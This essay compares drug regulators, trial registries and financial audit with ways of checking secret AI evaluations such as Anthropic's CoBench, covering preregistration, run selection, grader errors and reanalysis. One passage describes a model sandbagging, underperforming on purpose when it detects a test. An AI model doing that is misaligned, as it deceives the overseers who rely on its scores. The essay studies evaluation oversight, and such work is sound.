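# Checking confidential evidence: what drug regulation, trial registration and financial audit offer for secret AI evaluations

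## What has to be verified when an AI evaluation is secret

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. It consists of a set of tasks, the conditions under which the model attempts them, and rules for scoring the answers. The companies that develop AI models run many such tests before a release and publish the results in a system card, a long technical document that accompanies a new model, or in a periodic risk report.

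Some of these tests measure how well a model does AI research. The worry is that a model that could do the work of AI researchers might help to build its own successor, and that progress could then outrun the people trying to control it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the company's threshold for this risk. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. OpenAI grades the same ability in tiers. It put GPT-6.2 Astra in the High tier and GPT-6.2 Sol below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

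These verdicts can be disputed. Anthropic holds that Mythos 5.1 has not met its threshold, but the evaluation organisation METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 already had. A reader trying to decide who is right soon encounters a secret evaluation suite, which is a set of test tasks and scoring rules that a developer keeps private while publishing results from it. The reader gets a score and a description, and has to take the tasks, the model's answers and the grading on trust.

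Anthropic's CoBench is a current example. The company gives a model a technical problem that its engineers once solved, along with a snapshot of the codebase, logs, internal messages and documents from before they contained the answer. The model investigates and names the root cause, and an AI grader uses a rubric to compare this diagnosis with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2.

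Other suites look more like set exercises. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, Anthropic listed two internal AI research suites, one of which covered kernels (the low-level code that runs on AI chips), time-series forecasting, language-model training and a novel compiler. It also surveyed its staff about their use of the model. By September 2026 the company had stopped running its automated research tasks on new models, because recent models had beaten the highest human baselines on many of those tasks. Anthropic now relies mainly on CoBench, on what staff notice when they work with a model, and on internal measures of research speed, many of which it redacts. The evidence has become harder for outsiders to inspect as the models have improved.

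### Why developers keep the tasks private

Developers train models on text from the open web, so published tasks leak into training data. A later model may have seen both a task and its solution, in which case its score no longer shows whether it has the skill or remembers the answer. SWE-bench Verified, a public test of coding ability, contains 500 problems collected from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, rate its contamination risk as high. Secrecy keeps tasks off the open web, but the developer holds the tasks and can still train on them or on close imitations. In findings that Anthropic printed in the Mythos 5.1 card, METR was struck by the model's result on one research test but thought it plausible that training had specifically optimised the model for similar tasks.

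Trade secrets are the second reason, and probably the decisive one for a suite like CoBench. Anthropic could not publish the tasks without publishing its code and its employees' messages. The same concern limits what outside reviewers may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omitted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI has outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI's sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, even when the tester produced them.

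Some content is also dangerous to publish. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting information: that it was commercially sensitive, or that it would directly increase the risk of misuse. The danger is clearest for tests about weapons or hacking, but a detailed snapshot of a developer's internal systems would presumably help a thief as well.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for much more outside scrutiny of developers, but accepts that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It also argues that published information rarely establishes the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings.

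### A fictional case

Suppose a developer owns a secret suite of 400 tasks, taken from its own past research and engineering. It announces that its new model solved 31% of them (124 tasks). Under its published policy, a score of 50% (200 tasks) would trigger stricter safeguards, so the model goes on sale under its existing safeguards.

The reported score is 76 tasks below the threshold. Luck in the choice of tasks cannot easily explain that gap. If the 400 tasks are a random sample of the work they represent, the 95% margin of error around 31% is about 4.5 percentage points either way. If the model's true score is above 50%, something went wrong in how the developer measured or reported it. Unlike a drug company, which wants its trial to show a large effect, this developer gains from a low score, so its "unfavourable" results are the ones in which the model did well.

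### Five ways the 31% could mislead

The developer may have chosen the measure after seeing the results. Suppose a model attempts every task ten times, solving 31% of tasks on the first attempt and 54% at least once in ten. Both figures are true, and either could reasonably be the headline. They can differ widely because a model that solves a task one time in ten will, if the attempts are independent, solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. A developer that sees both figures and then makes the first attempt the official measure has chosen its own result without reporting a false figure. A developer can also change a threshold after seeing the results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains an updated threshold for automated AI research alongside the assessment of the models. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable, and argued that the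 bar for changing such rules should be much higher than it is, above all when an event is pending. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) also complained that a later model's scores on biological tests had risen without triggering anything, and asked how high they would have to be to do so.

The developer may also have left out unfavourable runs. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting its best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. If the developer ran the suite six times under different settings, with scores from 31% to 53%, and published only the lowest, every word of the announcement could still be accurate. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found it somewhat more useful for that kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the newer model tended to run shorter investigations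 on the same token budget (the allowance of text a model may process). The company doubted that this had moved the score much, but an outsider cannot check.

False records are a cruder problem. The evidence for a score is the run log, a full record of the model version, settings, attempts, transcripts and scores. Somebody could alter the scores, delete transcripts, or attach the log of a weaker model. Somebody could also attach the wrong log by accident, because developers save many snapshots of a model during training and test several. Staff surveys leave less detailed records than task suites, and carelessness alone can make them unreliable. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR noted that one survey respondent had never directly given an answer that bore on the company's case.

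The analysis may also be wrong even when the records are genuine. An AI grader may lower the score by rejecting correct answers worded differently from the reference solution. It would have to reject 38% of correct answers to turn a true 200 into a reported 124, which is a lot, but a badly written rubric could cause that. Broken tasks also affect the score. If 60 of the 400 tasks are unsolvable because a necessary file is missing, the model has solved 124 of 340, or 36%. That correction is valid but changes no decision. Comparisons between models can go wrong just as easily. Anthropic warns that its September CoBench scores are not directly comparable with those in the August report because they rest on a slightly larger set of problems.

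The hardest question to settle is whether the test measures what the developer claims. CoBench tests diagnosis, but research staff also choose questions, design experiments and decide when to give up, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could replace them. A low score is stronger evidence that it could not, provided that anyone able to do the whole job could also do the diagnosis. Anthropic uses low scores this way, with a cutoff of 85% that it chose by its own judgement.

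How the developer selected the tasks can matter as much as what the tasks require. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic filtered CoBench to exclude tasks that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. This is reasonable because easy tasks cannot show improvement, but the score then describes only the harder tasks. Suppose that the fictional developer began with 600 tasks and dropped 200 for the same reason. If the new model can also solve those 200, it solves 324 of the original 600, or 54%, compared with the published 31%. Whether it has crossed the threshold then depends on which set of tasks the policy refers to.

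A model might also deliberately underperform when it detects a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Even with authentic logs and correct arithmetic, the resulting score would be weak evidence of what the model can do. OpenAI has given some outside testers access to models' reasoning traces partly so that they can look for sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of it.

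A verifier (an outside person or body that checks a claim using evidence the public cannot see) has to know which of these faults a given procedure can detect. Recomputing the score from the run log might expose a bad grader, but it would not show that a correctly computed score of 124 out of 400 came from the lowest of six runs.

### Three older systems of checking

Medicine and finance met versions of this problem long ago, and three institutions grew up around different parts of it.

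A drug regulator examines the evidence for a medicine before a company may sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision itself, while the European Medicines Agency makes a recommendation to the European Commission, which decides for the European Union. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a clinical trial and its data, submits the trial's plan, results and analysis. The FDA also generally expects patient-level data, meaning each participant's record rather than totals and averages, so that its own statisticians can rerun the analysis. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and compare what the sponsor submitted with the patients' charts. Much of the file stays confidential, but the public sees the decision and a summary of the reasons. These checks are mainly meant to catch wrong analysis and false records. Regulators also advise sponsors before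 the large trials begin on which outcomes would count as evidence of benefit. This gives some protection against measures that are chosen late or have little to do with patients' health.

Trial registries do a much smaller job, and do it in public. A registry is an open database, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, in which the sponsor describes a trial before enrolling the first participant. The dated entry names the primary outcome, the one measure by which the trial is to be judged. Registry staff do not inspect patients' charts or rerun the statistics. But anyone can compare the entry with the published article and spot outcome switching, where researchers report a different main measure from the one they named in advance and do not disclose the change. Readers can also find trials that began but never reported results. Registries were thus built to guard against measures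 chosen after the fact and unfavourable results left unpublished. They offer almost no defence against a sponsor that registers properly and then invents its data.

Financial auditors check the accounts that a company prepares. The company opens its ledgers, contracts and bank records to an outside accounting firm. The firm tests a selection of transactions, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and publishes a short opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects, which means free of errors large enough to change a reader's decision. The underlying records remain private, but others can rely on the published opinion. Brundage and colleagues use this arrangement as one of their precedents for AI. Auditors look mainly for false records and misapplied accounting rules, the counterpart of a wrong analysis. They also search for debts and losses that the company has left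 out. They do not judge whether profit is a good measure of the company's worth, because accounting standards already specify what the accounts must show. No comparable standard yet specifies what a test of AI research ability must contain, so a verifier who confirmed all 124 solved tasks would still have to judge whether the full set of 400 tasks was a suitable test.

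## Fixing the measure before the result is known

The fictional developer's first-attempt score of 31% and ten-attempt score of 54% were both accurate. The problem was choosing between them after the results were known. Medicine's remedy is prespecification, which means writing down the measure, the analysis and the pass mark before anyone knows a result. Trial registries have routinely made these plans public for about twenty years, so researchers can count how often people report something different from what they registered.

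### What a trial registers

Besides the primary outcome, a registry entry describes the patients, the treatment, the comparison group and the planned size of the trial. It also names any secondary outcomes, which the researchers will measure but not use to judge the trial. The sponsor may edit the entry during the trial, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions, so a reader can still see the original entry.

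Comparing the registry entry with the published article works only if the registered outcome is specific. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, a study in the medical journal *BMJ*, counts a primary outcome as complete if the entry gives the measurement variable, the metric, the method of aggregation and the time point. For blood pressure, a complete entry could be systolic blood pressure (the variable), as a change from each patient's starting value (the metric), averaged over each group (the aggregation), after 12 months (the time point). A sponsor that registers only "blood pressure" can wait for the data and then choose between the 6-month and 12-month results, or between the average fall and the share of patients who ended below some limit.

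A registry entry is short, so the detailed rules for the analysis go into a statistical analysis plan. The plan states which participants to include, how to handle dropouts and missing measurements, which statistical test to run, and whether anyone may look at the data partway through. Statisticians should finish it before they learn which participants received the drug, because after that they could choose the method that gives the result they want.

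Trial registration was voluntary for a long time. Then the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that from July 2005 its journals would not publish a new trial unless the sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required registration for most trials of drugs and medical devices, along with the posting of results, and set fines for noncompliance.

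Naming a single measure limits the chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has about a 5% chance of passing on one outcome. On ten independent outcomes, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes overlap, since patients who avoid heart attacks also tend to live longer, and this lowers the figure. Measuring at more time points or averaging the results in more ways raises it again.

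### Whether registration changed the results

Large heart trials provide striking evidence that registration matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Only the later trials had all been registered before publication; none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half might have been reported as successes if researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results.

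But a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that registration caused the change, because other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly moved (60% before, 64% after), and the industry funding common in the later trials should have pushed results towards favourable findings. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new drugs less to add, and approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998.

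The use of easier measures in earlier trials does not explain the fall. About half of those trials judged success by a stand-in for health, such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, which may be easier to change than rates of death or heart attack. But excluding all trials that used stand-ins still leaves benefit in 7 of 14 earlier trials and 1 of 21 later ones. It is less clear that registration does explain the fall, because 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. They presumably chose their outcomes without a registry and registered partway through, which constrains a trial much less than registering before the first patient enrols. The 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review across many fields of medicine, found that 33 of 120 very large trials favoured the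 treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains some of the drop in heart trials, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### How often researchers depart from the entry

Registration cannot do much if researchers ignore their own entries and nobody checks. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the protocol (the trial's full written plan) if they could find one that predated the trial, and otherwise with the registry entry. Nine trials had no fault that called for a correction. Some of the other 58 had no faults beyond missing secondary outcomes or undeclared additions. Reporting was better for primary outcomes, with 76% reported correctly, although 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one. Under COMPare's *Methods*, a change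 to an outcome counted as correct reporting if the researchers had declared and explained it.

The team then sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. One journal replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another suggested that switching was acceptable if the main results stood. All five had endorsed the reporting guideline that the letters cited. Checking each trial had taken one to seven hours, so few ordinary readers would do it.

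Even a diligent reader can miss a switch, because the sponsor may have edited the entry to match the article. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, went through the earlier versions of the entries for 1,746 randomised trials at German university hospitals. In 393 of them (23%) the primary outcome changed after the trial had started. In 142 (8%) the change was major, meaning that the researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. (A preliminary count by the same team, in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Changes to Prespecified Trial Outcomes*, gave 592 of 1,747 for changes to outcomes of any kind.)

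For a random sample of 292 trials, Holst and colleagues also read the published article. In 41 cases (14%), the article matched the latest registry entry, and the change was visible only in older versions of the entry. The primary outcome had changed at some stage in 161 of the 292 trials, and two of the 161 articles mentioned the change. Many of these changes were small, such as moving a measurement from 24 hours to 48, but 67 trials had a major one.

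Observational research looks no better. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, the *BMJ* study, covered 124 cohort studies, which compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, without assigning them at random. Only 30 had specified their primary outcome completely. Researchers switched outcomes in 60 studies and explained the switch in two. The switch favoured a statistically significant result in 44 of the 57 studies where its direction could be determined. This is the most damaging figure, because changes made for practical reasons should not favour significant results so heavily. Outcome switching has not died out. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* reports a high-impact change to a primary outcome in 26 of 54 trials.

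### When the regulator looks past a failed outcome

A journal reader can only complain about a switched outcome, whereas a drug regulator can refuse the drug, though it may still approve one whose trial missed its primary outcome. *Study: 10% of FDA approved drugs since 2018 had pivotal trials that missed primary endpoints* (Craven, 2023) summarises research by Johnston and colleagues on 210 drugs that the FDA approved between 2018 and 2021. (A pivotal trial is one of the main trials behind an application, and "endpoint" is another word for outcome.) For 21 of the drugs, at least one primary outcome in a pivotal trial had shown no significant effect. The FDA pointed to success in another pivotal trial for 13 of them, which is a reasonable answer when a company has run several. It cited secondary or exploratory outcomes for ten, and a favourable post hoc analysis, one devised after the results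 were known, for seven. These reasons overlap, so the figures do not show how many of the drugs had only a post hoc analysis in their favour.

The rules are looser still for accelerated approval. A sponsor may show that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and may confirm the benefit after the drug is on sale. The US health department's inspector general reviewed 24 such approvals in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) and criticised three, two of them because the FDA had evaluated analyses outside the sponsor's original plan. The inspectors had picked ten of the 24 because interviewees already had concerns about them, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often such problems occur.

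The best known of the three drugs is aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease. Its sponsor ran two trials of identical design to test whether the drug slowed mental decline. An interim analysis suggested that it might not work, and the sponsor stopped both trials. When the remaining data came in, one trial had succeeded and the other had not. The FDA worked with the sponsor to explain the difference, and then turned to a surrogate outcome, the reduction of amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain). The FDA's statistical reviewer found this unacceptable, because the sponsor had designed the trials to test mental decline. Of the 11 outside advisers, ten voted against accepting the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2021 without asking the advisers to vote on it, and three of them resigned. The sponsor announced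 in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

Senior FDA officials justified the approval by citing patients' great need and a link between clearing plaques and slower decline in the successful trial. In 2023 a confirmatory trial of lecanemab, another drug that clears plaques, verified a clinical benefit. The plan for aducanumab did not stop the approval, but with it the statistician could say exactly which commitment the FDA was setting aside, and inspectors could trace the departure years later.

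Exceptions can also become precedents. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, because of a rise in a muscle protein that its review team thought too small to matter. According to HHS OIG, the FDA later referred to that decision when it approved three more drugs based on the same measure. One reviewer saw no clear evidence that one of these drugs met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

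### What an AI developer would have to write down

An AI developer acts as both sponsor and regulator. It chooses the test, runs it and decides what the score means, so it is bound by its own threshold only if it chooses to be. Few developers have made detailed commitments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist for chemical and biological tests. None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions, and none gave full details of elicitation. Anthropic's 85% threshold for CoBench is more definite, although CoBench is only part of the company's evidence.

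Several proposals would go further. The checklist that Reed and colleagues used, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), asks developers what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered that interpretation in public or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to commit to their methods and decision rules before a run and to document any deviation. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol in which the plan is registered at the end of the planning stage, either publicly or only with a review board or another trusted party. Private registration would suit a secret suite.

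For the fictional suite of 400 tasks, a deposit would have to settle at least the following.

| Item | What the developer might deposit | What it could otherwise do after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | A digital fingerprint of the 400 task files, and the rule for selecting them | Drop tasks that the model solves |
| Model checkpoint | The exact saved version of the model, or a rule that identifies it | Report a weaker version |
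| Scoring | The rubric, the AI grader, and the treatment of broken tasks and unreadable answers | Regrade until the score moves |
| Attempts | One attempt per task, averaged over three full runs | Choose between 31% and 54% |
| Elicitation budget | Prompts, tools, tokens and time allowed for each task | Call a badly equipped run the official one |
| Threshold | 50%, and what follows from a score just below it | Move the bar |

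A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so a developer can publish the fingerprint without revealing the tasks and later prove to a verifier that the tasks have not changed. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), researchers fixed their plan this way on 3 October 2026, kept a time-stamped list of every later change, and declared that three of their training runs predated the plan.

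The entry in the scoring row can decide the conclusion. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which o3 and an older OpenAI model, o1, both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. The makers of the test later required the models to find every correct answer, and o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and the makers had not yet published their preferred one, so this was not a trick. Still, someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

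Developers can reasonably object to fixing a threshold because the science is young and a good decision weighs many kinds of evidence. FDA officials said much the same about aducanumab. Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer registers an indicative list of results that would signal higher risk, without promising to be bound by it. For AI research ability, where much of the evidence comes from staff impressions, that is probably as much as a developer would accept. If the listed results appeared and the verdict stayed the same, the developer would still have to explain why.

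### Picking among runs

Suppose the developer fixes everything in the table in advance except the number of runs, then runs the suite eight times and reports the lowest score. If the runs have independent random errors with a standard error of about 2.3 points (that of a 31% score on 400 tasks), the lowest of the eight scores will on average be 1.42 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, below the true score. A model with a true score of 34.3% would then have a reported score of about 31% on average.

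With the threshold at 50%, that hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for scores closer to the threshold. A model with a true score of 52% has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring below 50% on a single run, and roughly a four-in-five chance of doing so at least once in eight runs. Runs on the same 400 tasks would probably vary less than this, because they share the luck involved in choosing the tasks. Deliberately changing the settings can change the score far more than luck does. In the earlier example, six runs under different settings ranged from 31% to 53%.

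This kind of selection has been documented on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, though the companies involved wanted high scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let a few companies test many versions in private and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The team could count the private versions because the tests ran on a third party's website, where outsiders could collect the match-ups. Outsiders could not make that count if a developer ran the test suite only on its own computers.

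It is unclear how common selective reporting is elsewhere. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outsiders have measured lower scores on some benchmarks than the models' creators reported. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), however, found no statistically significant sign that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report or report scores strategically. It estimated models' abilities once from benchmarks on which leading developers publish scores and once from benchmarks on which they do not, then looked for a gap. The test was coarse, because a benchmark went into the first group if any leading developer had ever published a score on it.

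A developer can also select results by choosing which version of the model to test. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), companies' safety reports rarely give results both with and without safety measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, even if it could have done it.

### The private rehearsal

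Registration depends on the developer not already knowing the result, which is hard to establish for an AI test. A large clinical trial takes years and needs patients, hospitals, ethics committees and supplies of the drug, all of which leave records with people other than the sponsor. A company could hardly run one in secret and then register it as new. An AI developer could run its suite over a weekend, learn that the two scores are 31% and 54%, and then deposit a plan that makes the first attempt the official measure. Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration".

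The interval between plan and result can be very short even when researchers act in good faith. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered the evaluation of one model at 00:36 on 1 October 2026. By 15:31 the same day, Li had test results for that model and filed an amendment covering a second model, disclosing three design choices that drew on those results. The time stamps alone would not have shown that the first model's results had influenced the second evaluation's design.

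*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering a test for a model that nobody has released. Registration protects ordinary research because the data do not exist yet, but anyone with access to a model can rerun it at will. To test the proposal, the team built two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020 that should have contained none. The team looked for combinations of prompts and settings that produced a false finding on one model, then tried them on the next model to be released. Across 20 models, the false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on the review task and 32 of 44 on the other. In a final test, which the team registered in advance, six of seven false findings disappeared.

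An AI developer could likewise deposit its plan before the final checkpoint exists. This would protect well against a lucky run, but less well against a test that is weak by design. Many of the false findings were probably luck, since an unbiased setup had about a three-in-ten chance of crossing Thomas and colleagues' threshold on the second task. A lucky result seldom recurs, but a token budget that is too small would lower the next model's score as it lowered the last one's. The developer also saves snapshots throughout training, and could rehearse the test on one nearly identical to the finished model.

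An early deposit would at least record the small budget, so a verifier could object to it before the official run. Carro and colleagues argue that the power to demand even minor changes discourages post-registration, because a developer that has already run its test would have to rerun it on terms it did not choose. If the verifier doubles the token budget, for example, the developer can no longer safely predict the 31% it scored in rehearsal. Such a change is easy to demand and requires no access to the developer's computers.

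A more demanding remedy is to withhold the tasks from the developer until the model is final. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, describe a protocol for checking the claimed discoveries of AI research agents. In its formal version, an independent authority approves the question, holds the sealed test and anchors the records before the run begins. The team has so far tried the decision rules only on records it collected itself, without such an authority.

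The independence of whoever holds the tasks also matters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned, and that the two did not disclose their partnership until OpenAI released o3. Only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

A suite like CoBench poses a more basic difficulty, because the tasks come from the developer's own engineering work and the developer already has them. The developer could register a rule instead of a list of tasks, for example that the test will consist of every problem of a certain kind that its engineers solve in the three months after the deposit. Nobody could practise on these problems beforehand, because they would not yet have occurred. This would delay the test by some months, and scores on different sets of problems would be harder to compare.

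The remaining option is to let the developer rehearse but make it count every run. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, with no right of withdrawal. Ning and colleagues set an allowance for statistical error in advance and deduct from it for every audit that anyone starts, even if nobody finishes it. With a complete ledger of runs, the fictional developer could still run its suite eight times, but the verifier would see all eight scores. A developer that keeps its own ledger can leave a run out, however, so the verifier needs an independent record to check it against, such as a log of the computing time the developer used.

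A public registry of AI tests would bring a risk that medicine mostly avoids. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, points out that a registered experiment with no published result can reveal that somebody found something dangerous. To avoid this, a developer could publish only a fingerprint of its plan and leave the plan with the verifier. But with fingerprints alone, the developer could still choose its measure after seeing the results, by lodging ten plans that each name a different measure and later opening the one that suited it. The registry would have to show at least how many plans each developer had lodged for each model.

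## Recomputing the result from the raw records

A deposited plan records which calculation the developer promised to make, but someone still has to do the calculation. A verifier with the run log for the fictional suite could count the solved tasks and check whether the total is 124. This is the simplest kind of reanalysis, which means recomputing a result from the underlying records, by the original method or another. The FDA has reanalyzed drug trials for decades. Its disputes with sponsors are usually about which patients to count and what to assume about patients whose results are missing, rather than about arithmetic.

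### What the FDA receives

Reanalysis would be very slow if every sponsor organized its data differently. For drug trials that began after 17 December 2016, the FDA therefore requires patient-level data in standard formats maintained by CDISC, a nonprofit standards body.

One format, SDTM (the Study Data Tabulation Model), holds the data as the trial collected them. It has separate tables for demographics, laboratory results, side effects, and when and why each patient left. The other, ADaM (the Analysis Data Model), holds the tables the sponsor's statisticians built from those data to calculate the results.

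Suppose a patient in a blood pressure trial had a reading of 152 at the start and 139 at six months, then quit in the eighth month because of dizziness. The SDTM tables would hold the two readings, the date the patient quit and the reason. The ADaM table might have a single row for the patient's change at 12 months, with a value of −13. The sponsor had no 12-month reading, so it carried the six-month one forward, and a flag in the row should disclose this. Another flag shows whether the patient counts in the main analysis. A reviewer can trace the −13 back to the two readings and ask whether it is a fair guess for somebody who had stopped taking the drug.

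The sponsor also sends a file that defines every variable, a guide for reviewers, and a blank copy of the form that the hospitals filled in, marked to show where each answer is stored in the data. In its *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide*, the FDA also asks for the programs that created the analysis tables and produced the main results. Reviewers use the programs mostly to see exactly what the sponsor did, since the same sentence in a report can fit several different calculations.

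The FDA's statistician usually starts by reproducing the main result from the ADaM tables, following the statistical analysis plan. If the figures differ, the agency asks the sponsor in writing to explain. A match doesn't rule out mistakes made in building the ADaM tables, because the reproduced result would contain the same mistakes. Reviewers may therefore rebuild important variables from the SDTM tables.

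Reviewers then run their own analyses. They may include patients whom the sponsor left out, or remove a hospital with implausibly good results. They may change the assumptions about missing data, and they look at results by sex, age, race and region. This gives them a freedom to choose among analyses that sponsors lose through prespecification. They therefore use the extra analyses mostly to check whether the planned result holds under reasonable changes, and seldom to replace it.

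### A result that depends on the dropouts

A hypothetical trial assigns 200 patients to a drug and 200 to a placebo, and counts a patient as a success if their symptoms have halved after 12 weeks. Forty patients leave the drug group early, and ten leave the placebo group. The sponsor's tables list all 50 as "withdrew for personal reasons" and exclude them from the results. Among those who stayed, 100 of 160 patients on the drug and 95 of 190 on the placebo were successes.

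The FDA's reviewer reads the notes on the 40 people who dropped out and finds that most complained of nausea before leaving. Excluding them no longer looks harmless, because a drug that people cannot tolerate has not worked for them. The reviewer counts everyone who left as a treatment failure and reruns the same test.

| How the analysis treats patients who left | Improved on drug | Improved on placebo | Difference | p-value |
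|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes them | 100 of 160 (62.5%) | 95 of 190 (50%) | 12.5 points | 0.02 |
| Counts them as failures | 100 of 200 (50%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | 2.5 points | 0.62 |
| Assumes half of them improved | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 10 points | 0.04 |

A difference counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value in the sponsor's analysis is well below that threshold and the one in the reviewer's is well above it, although nobody has altered any measurements.

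The last row shows how a reviewer can reason about missing data. If half of the ten placebo patients who left would have improved, then at least 20 of the 40 who left the drug group must have improved for the result to stay significant. With 19, the p-value rises to 0.056. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. A doctor can then judge whether it is plausible that half of the patients who stopped taking the drug, mostly because of nausea, got better anyway, although the analysis does not show what happened to them.

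### Europe's experiment with raw data

Assessors for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), who come from the member states' national agencies, have instead relied mainly on the sponsor's own reports and summary tables. If an assessor doubts an analysis, they usually ask the sponsor to run another one. EU law already lets regulators request the underlying data, but sponsors do not routinely send them.

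In September 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the national agencies began to test recomputing results from the raw records. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, an interim report from 2024, describes the first 16 months. The pilot was meant to cover about ten applications in two to three years, using data that companies volunteered, and it had taken in five by December 2023. The companies submitted their data in the SDTM and ADaM formats, which reviewers found adequate.

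In a survey of participants, 83% of respondents saw added value for the assessment in at least one area, such as understanding the file better or having fewer questions for the company. 93% saw value in using the data to choose which hospitals to inspect. Respondents thought statistical reanalysis helped most with complex applications and with drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute. They also reported a shortage of people with the right skills, particularly statistical programmers. The report recommended extending the pilot, possibly beyond the original ten applications, and suggested simple standard analyses for every file, with deeper work for selected ones.

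These figures are participants' opinions. The EMA report does not say how many errors the reviewers caught, or whether any decision would have been different without the data. Five applications could hardly have shown this, especially since the companies had volunteered, and a company with something to hide presumably would not have.

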